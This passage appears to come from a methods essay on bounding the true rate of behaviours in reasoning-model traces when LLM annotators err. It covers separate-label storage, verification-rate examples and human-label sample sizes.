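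Egami and Shin report that their method performed well on real data where the models' errors were only approximately independent, so a little overlap in errors may do little harm. They recommend using different model families and varied prompts to reduce the overlap. But language models' errors can overlap heavily even across companies, and traces from late checkpoints may be hard for all of them. When some human labels are available, Egami and Shin suggest combining their method with one that uses those labels.

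Chen and colleagues do not assume independence, and estimate a range for the true rate instead of a single value. In a simulation with a true rate of 65%, an annotator labels each item five times, with an average recall and specificity of at least 70%. The average number of times an item is marked as having the behaviour limits the true rate to between 38% and 81%. The full distribution of these marks narrows the range to between 48% and 78%. It rules out 38%, for example, because every item with the behaviour would then have to receive all five marks, and only 21% of items did.

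Researchers can also narrow the range of possible true rates by storing each annotator's labels separately instead of keeping only the vote counts. In the toxicity data, when Chen and colleagues treated the three models' measured accuracy as exact, the separate labels limited the toxic share to between 50% and 71%. With only the number of models that had marked each response toxic, the range was 35% to 73%. Separate labels can expose a bad assumption too. If one annotator's assumed error rates imply a true rate below 20% and another's imply one above 30%, at least one set of assumptions is wrong. This can happen when researchers apply accuracy figures from early checkpoints to traces from later ones.

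### Are wide bounds any use?

Although a rise of "between 5 and 33 points" may be too imprecise to count as a finding, the main claim of some charts holds even under very generous ranges for the annotator's error rates. For example, Zeng and colleagues reported that verification rose from almost 0% to about 50% in Mistral-Small-24B. If GPT-4o marked 1% of responses at the start and had a recall of at least 50%, the true rate was then at most 2%. If it later marked as many as 30% of the responses that lacked verification, the true rate was still at least 29%. The direction would be in doubt only if the late false-positive rate were close to 50%.

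A rise from 30% to 34% in the annotated rate is not enough to conclude that the true rate rose. With the ranges from the first example, the true change could be anywhere from −10 to +20 points. A narrow confidence interval around the annotated rates would hide this uncertainty.

Bounds also help researchers decide where to use human labels. If recall is 85% and the false-positive rate is 5% throughout, the measured rise from 20% to 35% corresponds to a true rise of about 19 points. Human labels alone, on about 90 random traces per checkpoint, would give an 80% chance of confirming it. The measured rise from 30% to 34% corresponds to a true rise of 5 points. The same chance of confirming that rise would require about 480 human labels per checkpoint, even with the tuned correction of *PPI++* and unlimited machine labels. A team that can collect only 100 per checkpoint could settle the first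 claim but should report the second as undecided.
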